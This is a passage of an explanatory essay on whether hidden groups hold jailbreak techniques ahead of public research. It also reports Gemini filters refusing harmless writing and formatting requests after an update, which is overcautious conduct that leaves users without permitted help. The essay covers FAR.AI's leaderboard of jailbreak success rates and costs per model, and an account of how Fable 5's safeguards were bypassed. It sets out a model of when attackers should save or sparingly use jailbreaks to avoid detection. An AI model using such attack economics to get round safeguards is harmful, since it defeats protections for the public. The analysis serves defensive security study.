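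Similarly, OpenAI said its automated attacker was finding new prompt injection strategies before they appeared in real attacks, so the company had presumably not caught anyone using them.

As with zero-days, these reports can cover only what defenders notice. Attackers may also not need anything new, because someone blocked by one company's safeguards can try another company's model or download an open-weight one. UK AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's training to refuse, and that its developer cannot fix copies that other people are running. A criminal who can get the same help from such a model gains little from a secret jailbreak. A secret prompt injection could still be valuable, because the attacker has to hijack whichever agent the victim uses.

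### What is public about intelligence agencies

No intelligence agency has publicly described a jailbreak, prompt injection or other attack on an AI model that it discovered and kept for its own use. No one has leaked a collection of such attacks the way the Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's hacking tools. Outsiders do not know which agencies have working attacks, how many they have, or how long they have had them.

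Governments are known to receive attacks that others have found. The British and American testing institutes received all the successful attacks from the prompt injection competition described earlier. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give American officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks. It also agreed to join a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that a presidential order of 2 June 2026 had set up across government agencies. Anthropic had discussed that order with national security agencies, among others. It is not publicly known whether agencies that carry out attacks, as well as those that defend against them, can see the jailbreaks that companies hand over.

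The fact that intelligence agencies haven't disclosed any such attacks is very weak evidence of whether they have them. GCHQ waited 24 years to reveal that Cocks had invented RSA, and the public has been using safety-trained chatbots only since late 2022. Even if an agency found a general technique for jailbreaking them at the start, its lead is only about four years so far.

An agency would also find it harder to work in secret on a closed AI model than on a cipher. It can test an attack on a cipher using its own computers, but unless it has stolen Fable 5, it can test a jailbreak of that model only by sending the jailbreak to Anthropic. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days, partly so that its staff can look for jailbreaks. As with adversarial inputs, an agency could avoid some of this exposure by developing its attack on another model first.

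### How far public techniques go

FAR.AI tested how much an attacker could do with mostly public techniques. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak components from research papers, code repositories, online forums and chat groups, and added a few of their own. They expected developers to have blocked the best-known prompts, so they wrote a new version of each prompt that kept the idea behind it.

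These components could be combined in more than 100 million ways. The test covered 1,000 combinations that a computer picked at random and 500 that an experienced human attacker put together. The goal of each was to get useful answers to harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

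| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

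More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, and the estimated cost of breaking it for cyberattacks alone was $24. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, adds that a person could find the components of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes with a simple web search.

Timm and colleagues found that the expert produced far more jailbreaks than the random search, but both succeeded most often on the same combinations of model and subject. The two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On these two models, expertise mainly helped an attacker exploit weaknesses that anyone could have found.

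The result was the opposite for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations was universal against GPT-5.6 Sol, yet UK AISI had broken GPT-5.6 repeatedly, often within hours. The same was true of GPT-5.5, which FAR.AI had tested a few weeks earlier. This is probably the clearest public sign that someone has working attacks on leading models that are not in a collection of well-known techniques.

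The difference should not be attributed entirely to secret techniques, because the two teams worked under different conditions. UK AISI had inside information from OpenAI and tested GPT-5.6 before OpenAI had finished its fixes, while FAR.AI tested the released model as an ordinary customer would. FAR.AI also used only static attacks, which send prepared text regardless of the model's answers. It left out dynamic attacks, which keep adjusting until something works, because they would have cost too much to run on this scale. Several dynamic methods are public, so published attacks may still work on these models even though FAR.AI's combinations failed.

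*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) suggests that leaving out dynamic attacks, which adapt to the model's responses, makes a large difference. The study used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and three AI judges checked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising text almost never worked, and most successes came from dynamic attacks.

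FAR.AI's count may also be slightly low. Its staff checked a sample of 600 responses by hand and found that the automated judges had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. FAR.AI withheld some attacks, so even a study of mostly public techniques left some unpublished. Independent researchers may also be saving jailbreaks for later models.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a private report of a jailbreak led the American government to restrict a commercial AI model that had been on sale for three days. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a few trusted organisations for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards.

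On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate. Amazon would not discuss its conversations with the government.

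Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat that the government did not explain. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening.

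Anthropic at first had only a spoken description of the problem from the government. It then obtained a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and showed it to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She described it to *The Atlantic*, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Fable had refused to review some deliberately insecure code for security problems, but it had agreed to fix the code, and the researchers had then done some further work by hand. In her view this was "the model working as intended", since defenders need AI to find and repair flaws. (*The Atlantic* called it the White House's report and Axios called it Amazon's, but they were evidently describing the same document.)

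Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic had chosen her and given her the report, so her opinion is less independent than a review that both sides had agreed on.

Anthropic also tried to reproduce the results with other models. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do this too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not given access to any of the abilities that made Mythos unusual.

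The government was concerned about more than the flaws in the report. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, its stated reason was that hostile actors might get past Fable's safeguards. The model behind those safeguards was the same as Mythos 5, and sources told Axios that the report showed a way to reach dangerous parts of it. An administration official said that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Officials wanted time to prepare the government's security before anyone released a model that capable.

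A source familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic's attitude. The source said the company had dismissed the finding as isolated and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic's side replied that the government had known about the release in advance and had not objected.

Anthropic's tests address only part of the government's case. They show that what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable was available elsewhere, but not how much more someone could have got by using the same approach on harder targets. However, nobody has published evidence that the approach led to anything dangerous. Axios does not say whether the other companies that called had their own findings.

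Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks suspicious requests. The classifier stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming work. Anthropic says researchers at the American government's testing institute tried the old and new safeguards and agreed both were extremely strong.

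On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests. Neither he nor Anthropic announced that the review had uncovered a more serious jailbreak. Anthropic said it designed a later version, Fable 5.1, to let people look for vulnerabilities in source code, which suggests that the company still considered this kind of help fairly low-risk.

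Amazon's lead over the public was very short. Its researchers reported the technique two days after Fable's release, and Moussouris had described the main step in public by 16 June, a week after the release. The technique was simple enough that other users could easily have found it by accident. In the same week, another researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that he had only got the model to continue after it refused, and had not got past the separate filters that guard against the most dangerous uses.

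The episode is therefore poor evidence of a large hidden lead, even though the government treated the report as an emergency. It also showed that developers and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a private jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun to draft a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to Anthropic, the first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. A jailbreak that takes them no further gets the lowest rating, "informational", however well it works. The Amazon technique would get that rating if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

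The scale also covers how easily attackers could obtain a technique. A public technique gets the maximum score for this, as does one so easy to find that it might as well be public. A technique that a trusted person has reported and kept confidential can get zero. That is reasonable if nobody else has it, but a developer usually can't know this. Amazon's technique was confidential when officials first heard of it, but anyone asking Fable to fix their code might have found it.

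## Signals that could reveal a hidden lead

Outsiders rarely see private research on attacks directly, but they may see some of its effects. The holder may strengthen a product without saying why, stop publishing, recruit unexpected kinds of specialists, or pay high prices for certain attacks. Defenders may also catch one of the attacks in use, and documents may leak. All of these signals can have ordinary explanations too, which in AI are often more likely.

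### How much a signal should count

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signal supports the existence of a hidden lead. It is the chance of seeing the signal if there is a lead, divided by the chance of seeing it if there is none. If the ratio is close to 1, the signal is about equally likely either way, so it should change nobody's mind, however suspicious it looks.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that some group has a jailbreak technique at least a year ahead of open research. The outsider then notices something that is three times likelier if such a lead exists:

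1. A 20% chance means odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25, or 1 to 4.
2. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives 0.25 × 3 = 0.75.
3. Odds of 0.75 correspond to a chance of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 43%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 situations like this one, 20 involve a lead and 80 do not. If the signal appears in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, it will appear 12 times with a lead and 16 times without one, so 12 of the 28 situations with the signal, or 43%, involve a lead. Even after a fairly good signal, a lead is still less likely than not.

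A second signal with the same ratio would raise the chance to 69% only if the two signals are independent. If a company's new secrecy policy both reduces its publications and drives away a well-known researcher, an outsider who counts these as two signals will be far too confident.

Nobody has measured these ratios for real signals, so they are matters of judgement. Famous cases probably make them look higher than they are. People remember the NSA's change to SHA because it turned out to matter, but nobody keeps a list of unexplained changes that meant nothing.

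### Unexplained changes to a design

Designers who know of a secret attack may change their product to resist it without saying why. The changes to DES and SHA fit this pattern, and outsiders later published attacks that explained them. Some outsiders had correctly suspected that the DES changes had a secret purpose, but they mistook it for a trap door.

One sign of a hidden lead is that an unpublished attack stops working on a new version of a model. An outsider could look for this by keeping a working jailbreak private and trying it on each new version. If it fails, the developer may have found it too. Anyone who privately knew one of the strategies that OpenAI's automated attacker discovered would have seen it stop working when OpenAI updated the agent in Atlas.

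The signal is weaker for AI than it was for SHA, because developers change their models constantly. A new version may resist an attack because of general improvements in its training, even if nobody at the company knows of the attack. The outsider's tests could also reveal the attack, since every request to a closed model goes to its developer.

The outsider can rule out some of these explanations by also testing several unrelated attacks and some harmless requests on similar subjects. If they all start failing at once, the developer has probably tightened a broad filter. If only one attack fails, a specific fix is more likely.

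The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after an update, users found Google's Gemini app refusing harmless creative writing and even treating a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The release notes did not mention any change to the filters, so outsiders had to interpret the app's behavior without an explanation.

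The filter seemed to respond to isolated words, which looks more like clumsy tuning than a reaction to a secret attack. Google also had a public reason to tighten it, since a tester had complained on its developer forum on 9 August that the filters were missing explicit images.

Fable 5 was suddenly withdrawn in June after Amazon's researchers had reported a very simple technique. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so an outsider might have guessed that someone had a devastating jailbreak.

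A developer may know of an attack and leave it unfixed, so a lack of changes is weak evidence that it knows of none. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a security researcher's complaint that a jailbreak of Anthropic's models still worked in December and that nobody at the company was answering. In July, the researcher and colleagues from the CERT division of the Software Engineering Institute had described several ways around the models' safeguards. If the account is accurate, the company had been told of a weakness and had not fixed it.

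Changes to a model also reveal only what its developer knows. A criminal group cannot strengthen someone else's model, and has no reason to want to. An intelligence agency can't either, but it might tell its own staff to stop using a particular AI agent. An unexplained instruction like that would be worth noticing.

### Attacks captured in use

A captured attack that uses an unpublished technique is the strongest of these signals, because it proves that somebody had the technique. The Flame malware is the clearest case, but outsiders still don't know when its makers devised their method, so a capture may reveal little about how long a lead is.

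Investigators also have to recognise that a technique is new. Stevens could tell Flame's attack from his own only because the forged signature contained mathematical traces of the method. A jailbreak prompt may contain no such traces. One attacker could adapt an old prompt and another could use a secret search program to arrive at the same text, which alone would not show which method produced it. Investigators can also wrongly call a technique new if they have missed an earlier description of it on an obscure forum.

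For AI models, the signal would be a successful attack in a developer's records that matches nothing in the published literature. Developers' threat reports have so far described mostly familiar methods. But an attacker can spread an attack over many accounts and harmless-looking requests, so no single record contains all of it. An attack on an open-weight model can run entirely on the attacker's own computer and leave no record with the developer. Even a developer that catches a new attack may train its models to resist it without disclosing it publicly.

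### Silence in a once-open literature

When researchers who used to publish freely on a subject all stop at once, they may have found something worth hiding. The best-known example is research on uranium fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, which scientists discovered in December 1938. Physicists soon realised that each split might release neutrons that would split more atoms, which could make a nuclear reactor or a bomb possible.

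In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) describes how the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on nuclear fission. His first attempt, in spring 1939, almost succeeded. American laboratories agreed to hold back their papers, and leading British physicists supported the plan. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, partly because it wrongly believed that the American press had already reported the important result. In April the group published an estimate of the number of neutrons released in fission, which led physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

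Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939. American scientists continued until the middle of 1940. One of their last papers, in June, reported the first step in producing plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send all papers on fission to a committee that decided which to withhold.

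The silence concealed important results, including Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they could never get enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war.

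The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the silence in 1942. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), he searched the journals for work on fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He wrote to Stalin that both sides must be working on a bomb. Flyorov had also helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet project, later recalled that the lack of any American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. (The recollection reached JF Ptak Science Books through a memoir by the American physicist Herbert York.)

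Flyorov was right about the Americans and the British. The Germans were also doing secret work, but according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, Soviet scientists who went to Germany in 1945 found that it had not got very far. Germany's journals had been just as silent as America's, so silence was a poor guide to progress. It was not even a sign of a large government programme when it began in America. Physicists there imposed it on themselves, while the official uranium committee did almost nothing. (The effect of Flyorov's letter is also uncertain. Linda Hall Library writes that Stalin promptly set up a bomb programme in response, but the museum says it is unclear whether he ever saw it.)

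In December 2025 Scott Aaronson warned that something similar might be happening in quantum computing. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, he predicted that researchers would at some point stop publishing estimates of the quantum computer needed to break encryption in real use, and said this point might already have passed. He called it "the clearest warning that I can offer in public right now", which could mean he knew more than he could say.

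A reader objected that anyone able to build such a machine would also know how to use it. Aaronson replied that companies would rent out their machines over the internet and might not be able to tell whether a customer's program hid an attack. Researchers could at least avoid giving the best methods to unsophisticated hackers.

His warning was well timed, since Gidney had already found his improved circuits and Google was about to withhold them. But Google published the estimates and kept only the method secret, so someone watching for the estimates to stop would not have noticed that anything was being withheld. Google's researchers had also kept publishing closely related work, so there was no obvious silence to notice.

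### Limits on publishing at AI companies

AI companies have also become more secretive, but they could have done so without a hidden lead in attacks. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper on a six-month embargo for "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers blocked some papers.

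The motive seems to have been commercial. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind held back work in which its own models did badly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If any of those weaknesses were security flaws, DeepMind had private knowledge of how to attack a competitor's product, but this is unclear from the reports. The blogger Berkowitz notes that DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year and argued that the new process stopped researchers from wasting time on work it would not release.

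Restrictions on publishing can be hard to see from outside if researchers keep publishing regularly. Nicholas Carlini, a prominent researcher on attacks against AI models, left DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) writes that getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He says outsiders might have thought he was publishing without trouble, but he had managed it only by forcing his papers through regardless of the rules.

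Companies may also limit what outside testers publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication until at least early October 2026, because they feared testers working inside the companies would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that its previous testers decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports.

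Many AI companies have never published much. A study led by John Ioannidis of Stanford University searched for papers from all 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never played a leading role in a scientific paper, according to a Chinese news report (许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*). OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight had led five or more papers. The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, which many companies prefer.

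Silence from an AI company is therefore weak evidence of a hidden lead, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Flyorov's method requires a group that used to publish on attacks and has stopped, and it works better when the group's other publications can be used for comparison. Suppose a laboratory normally publishes 20 papers a year on attacks and 100 on other subjects. If it publishes 5 on attacks and 25 on other subjects the next year, it has probably become stricter about publishing in general. If it publishes 5 and 100, the change is specific to its work on attacks, although the reason could simply be that one productive researcher left.

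### Unusual hiring

An organisation that hires a specialist it has no obvious use for may know of a use that outsiders do not. In a 2008 message to a cryptography mailing list, Jerry Leichter recalled that a friend's doctoral supervisor, who worked in algebraic geometry, had left academia for the NSA in about 1975. Algebraic geometry includes the study of elliptic curves, and it seemed to have no practical applications at the time. Academics did not propose using elliptic curves for encryption until 1985.

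A few years later, Leichter's friend met the mathematician and asked him how it felt not to publish. The mathematician said that perhaps 30 specialists had understood his university papers, and that slightly fewer people read his work now, but "they really appreciate what I do".

If the NSA hired the mathematician in Leichter's story for his knowledge of elliptic curves, it could have been about ten years ahead of published research. But the story is second-hand and does not include what he worked on. The NSA employs many mathematicians, some of whom presumably work outside their original fields. Leichter remembered this one because elliptic curves later became important. An outsider in 1975 would have had no reason to single him out from the agency's other recruits.

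For AI, the obvious signal is who hires people known for attacking models. Developers hire them openly to improve their defences, so a move to a developer is very weak evidence of a hidden lead. The evidence would be stronger if an intelligence agency or a spyware company hired several of them, or if any of these organisations began recruiting from a field with no known connection to AI security.

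Outsiders can easily misread a job change. Carlini moved from DeepMind to Anthropic partly because he expected to be able to publish more, though the move might have looked like a sign that Anthropic was collecting attacks. He wrote that Anthropic treated safety as research to be shared, not as a competitive advantage. An outsider who already knew about DeepMind's restrictions should not have counted his departure as a second, independent signal.

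A researcher who stops publishing after changing jobs may simply be on paid leave. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that DeepMind's contracts prevent some senior staff from working elsewhere for a year after they leave.

### Prices paid for attacks

The price of an attack can indicate how many people have one to sell. In May 2020 Zerodium, which bought exploits and resold them to governments, announced that it would stop buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for two to three months because it had received too many. No public database showed such a surplus. Zerodium had a reason to exaggerate the supply, since that would lower prices, but refusing to buy also meant giving up exploits it could have resold.

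The price of an attack is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on demand as well as supply. If buyers offer more, fewer people may have the attack, or more people may want to use it. An advertised reward may also never lead to a sale. Anthropic's private programme for Fable 5, for example, received no working jailbreaks before the launch.

Outsiders can compare the price offered for a jailbreak with the cost of finding one using public techniques. Timm and colleagues estimated that a random search would find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58. Someone offering $50,000 for one would presumably want it to do something that public techniques could not, such as avoid detection. A high offer for a jailbreak of Fable 5 would reveal much less, because the same search had found nothing after an estimated $14,000. The price could be high because nobody had a jailbreak or because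 the few people who did were reluctant to sell.

Outsiders have little price data. *Public Disclosures* lists jailbreaks that researchers have submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for buying reports of weaknesses in AI models. The entries summarise each technique and rate its severity but omit prices and dates, so outsiders can't use the list to see whether some kinds of attack are becoming scarcer or more expensive.

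### Leaks and declassified papers

Leaks and declassified papers can show when a private discovery was made, which the other signals rarely do. The British papers on public-key encryption are the best example. In 1940, Breit's committee expected to eventually publish the fission papers it was holding back, each with its original date.

Even small changes to an official document can reveal a secret. In 1945 the American government released a history of the atomic bomb project. One sentence revealed that some fission products had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford, Washington, from working. Someone evidently reconsidered, because the sentence is missing from the edition that Princeton University Press then published. The Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their version included the missing sentence word for word, so they had evidently compared the two editions.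 The deletion would have shown them which detail the Americans most wanted to hide.

Outsiders could make the same kind of comparison with successive versions of an AI company's safety documents. OpenAI told Reuters that outside testers may say when it has made large cuts to their reports, which would at least show readers where to look more closely.

Leaked documents can also mislead, because they are often vague or incomplete. The American intelligence budget that Snowden leaked did not explain the new codebreaking abilities it mentioned, and officials asking for money have reason to make their programmes sound impressive. Searching declassified titles, as Shamir did with the NSA's, carries the opposite risk of missing a real lead, because an agency may have used a different name for the same idea.

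The lack of a leak is stronger evidence against a hidden lead at an AI company than at an intelligence agency. AI companies leak a lot. For example, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI fear some unreleased models are too dangerous ever to release. If one of these companies had a large collection of attacks far ahead of published research, there is a fair chance that someone would have mentioned it by now, although employees may be more willing to share a general worry than a working attack. Intelligence agencies can keep secrets for decades, as GCHQ did, so the lack of a leak there means very little.

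### Why a lack of new attacks is weak evidence

Outsiders will see a secret technique for attacking AI models only if its holder uses it and a defender catches it, recognises it as new, and says so. Someone could therefore be far ahead of published research even though developers have reported few new kinds of attack.

Suppose a holder with a long lead has a 40% chance of using the technique in a given year. If it does, a defender has a 50% chance of catching the attack, and then a 50% chance of recognising and reporting it. The chance of a public report is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%, so outsiders have a 90% chance of hearing nothing even though the lead exists. If nobody has a lead, they are certain to hear nothing. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9, and a year without reports lowers the estimated chance of a lead only from 20% to about 18%.

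These percentages are invented, but the result stays much the same as long as any one of the three steps is unlikely. If each step had a 90% chance, a quiet year would lower the estimate from 20% to about 6%. Better monitoring could make the second and third steps more likely, but the first depends on the holder, who may have a good reason to wait.

### An attacker who waits for stronger AI

An essay published in July 2026, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, sets out a simple model of why attackers might hold jailbreaks back. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and block, but the same jailbreak could be more useful later, if it still works, because AI models keep improving. An attacker has to weigh the risk of losing it against the benefit of using it on a more capable model.

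The calculation uses three quantities, all in months. D is how long the attacker waits. The half-life, h, is the time in which the chance that the jailbreak still works falls by half. The doubling time, t, is how long AI capability takes to double. Using the jailbreak today is worth 1 unit, and each doubling of capability adds another unit, so a jailbreak that would earn a criminal $100 now would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting is the chance that the jailbreak still works multiplied by what it would then be worth:

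expected value = 2^(−D/h) × (1 + D/t)

The value of a working jailbreak grows by the same amount each month, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of what it is already worth. The chance that it still works falls by the same percentage every month. The best time to use it is when the percentage gain no longer exceeds the percentage loss. In calculus terms, this is where 1/(t + D) equals (ln 2)/h, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The best delay is therefore:

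D = h/ln 2 − t, or zero if this is negative

The essay sets t at 4.3 months, the time in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubles, according to the research organisation METR. With that figure, waiting is worthwhile only if the half-life is longer than about three months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Value if it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
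| 3 months | About 0 | 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 4.0 | 1.9 |

An attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of a year would therefore nearly double its expected value by leaving it unused for 13 months, even though it would more likely than not have stopped working by then. Defenders would see no sign of the jailbreak during that time.

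The essay says secret software flaws last a median of about five years before someone discloses them, based on Ablon and Bogart's study. A jailbreak that lasted as long would have a best delay of almost seven years. Jailbreaks probably don't last nearly as long because developers replace models so often, but nobody has published a half-life for secret ones. The complaint that Anthropic left a reported jailbreak working for months suggests some may last longer than expected.

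### How far the waiting model can be trusted

The best delay depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling of capability adds the same value, and the essay acknowledges that this could be wrong in either direction. If the value of a jailbreak doubled along with capability, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life of 6 or 12 months would always gain by waiting longer, and so would never use it. If the value stopped growing after one doubling, nobody would wait longer than 4.3 months. A thief who only needs a model to write convincing emails may already have all the capability they can use, while a government planning to attack well-defended networks may gain a lot from each new model.

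The model also allows only one use of the jailbreak, but an attacker might use it quietly today and again later. Suppose one use today is worth 1 unit and, with a half-life of six months, saving the jailbreak for the best later date is worth 1.22. Using it both times is better than waiting unless the first use has more than an 82% chance of exposing it (1 ÷ 1.22 = 0.82). With a half-life of 12 months, the threshold is 53%. Most attackers who can hide their activity should therefore do better by using a good jailbreak sparingly than by saving it. Sparing use would give defenders at least a few chances to catch it.

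Waiting makes sense only if stronger models become available. The employees Mills describes fear that some may never be safe to release. Suppose there is an even chance that no stronger model will come out, and the attacker must choose a delay in advance. On average, the jailbreak then gains value half as fast, as if the doubling time were 8.6 months. For a jailbreak with a half-life of six months, the best delay falls from 4.4 months to almost nothing. For one with a half-life of 12 months, it falls from 13 months to about nine. New models also bring new safeguards, so the release an attacker is waiting for may stop the jailbreak from working.

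Attackers may be less patient than the model assumes. A criminal who needs money this month will value later profits less, and anyone who suspects that a rival has the same jailbreak has a reason to use it first. According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but it gives no direct evidence that any are. It also suggests that many capable attackers have not yet looked for jailbreaks because current AI models are too weak to interest them. That would help explain why new techniques are rare, but these attackers would have no hidden lead because they have not discovered anything yet.

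If attackers are saving their best techniques, clusters of unfamiliar ones should appear soon after developers release much stronger models. Developers could look for these clusters in their records, but a stronger model also gives people a new reason to invent attacks. A developer could distinguish saved techniques from new ones by trying each on its older models. A saved technique should usually work on the model its holder first developed it against, while one invented for the new model might not work on older models.

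## Turning the evidence into an estimate

An outsider needs a starting estimate before signals can raise or lower it. One way to get one is to multiply a guess at how many new techniques a holder discovers each year by a guess at how long each stays private. Past leads in cryptography offer some guidance on how long secrets last, but the number of discoveries is mostly guesswork.

### Choosing a holder and a kind of attack

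The estimates here cover only jailbreak techniques that work on at least one leading closed model and that no public source describes. An estimate of all secret attacks on AI would combine groups and methods that have little in common. For example, a company that tests its own chatbot every day may know many jailbreaks but no way to poison a rival's training data. Testers have also published more about the effort jailbreaks take than about most other attacks, so there is some evidence on which to base the guesses.

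The three holders are a leading developer, a state agency that wants to use its attacks, and a criminal group. The results would not carry over to data poisoning, because anyone can type a prompt but testing a poisoning attack means training a model, so fewer people are likely to independently discover the same technique.

### The average of five past leads

Outsiders can at least roughly estimate the lead times of five discoveries. Ellis was 6.4 years ahead, Cocks 3.3 years, the IBM team 16 years and Google's quantum circuits one year. Williamson's lead was somewhere between three months and 2.8 years, and two years is a reasonable guess.

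The ordinary average is 5.7 years, but more than half of that comes from the IBM team's 16 years. A geometric mean gives one very long lead less influence. It multiplies the five numbers and takes the fifth root:

6.4 × 3.3 × 2 × 16 × 1 ≈ 676, and the fifth root of 676 is about 3.7 years

With the shortest possible lead for Williamson the result is 2.4 years, and with the longest it is 3.9.

Three of the five leads come from colleagues in one GCHQ office who worked on the same problem, and GCHQ disclosed their results together. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* reports that experts believe GCHQ's claims, but even if every date is right, these leads are closer to one case than to three. Merging them into a single lead of 3.5 years hardly changes the geometric mean, which becomes 3.8 years, but it greatly increases the uncertainty. If the three resulting cases were a random sample,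 a standard 95% confidence interval for the typical lead would run from about six weeks to 120 years.

The historical cases of secret leads are not a random sample, because a secret organisation's failure to discover something seldom leaves a record. The few known failures, such as GCHQ missing the knapsack system and IBM missing linear cryptanalysis, came up only in passing.

Digital signatures and the flaw in the Clipper chip are two more examples. A median can include leads of zero, but a geometric mean can't, because multiplying by a zero makes the whole product zero. The median of the five dated leads is 3.3 years, and adding the four zeros lowers it to one year.

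### Correcting for leads that are still secret

The average also leaves out leads that have not ended, which biases it in the opposite direction. The public learned of the GCHQ and IBM discoveries about 20 to 28 years after they were made. If agencies are as slow to disclose today, most of what they have discovered since the early 2000s is still secret, including anything they know about modern chatbots.

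Older cases show how easily a lead can go unrecorded. According to Singh, the Victorian mathematician Charles Babbage broke the Vigenère cipher but got no credit, apparently because the British government wanted to use his method in the Crimean War. Aldrich writes that in the early 1950s officials realised that cipher machines gave off signals from which an eavesdropper up to 200 yards away could recover the original message. He thinks this was really a rediscovery, so even the date of the secret discovery is uncertain.

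The constant-risk model that Ablon and Bogart used for software exploits offers a simple correction. It counts the years that unfinished leads have lasted so far, but divides only by the number that have ended:

average lead = (years in ended leads + years so far in running leads) ÷ number of ended leads

In the imaginary laboratory described earlier, half the leads last two years and half last 20, so the true average is 11 years. The 28 leads that had ended averaged about five years. The correction also counts the total of about 202 years that the other 22 had been running, which raises the estimate to 12.

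The five cryptographic leads total 28.7 years. If two other discoveries have each been secret for 15 years so far, the corrected average is (28.7 + 30) ÷ 5, or 11.7 years. If there are five such discoveries, it is 20.7 years. The formula depends on how many leads are still running and how old they are. Outsiders don't know either number, so they have to try several guesses.

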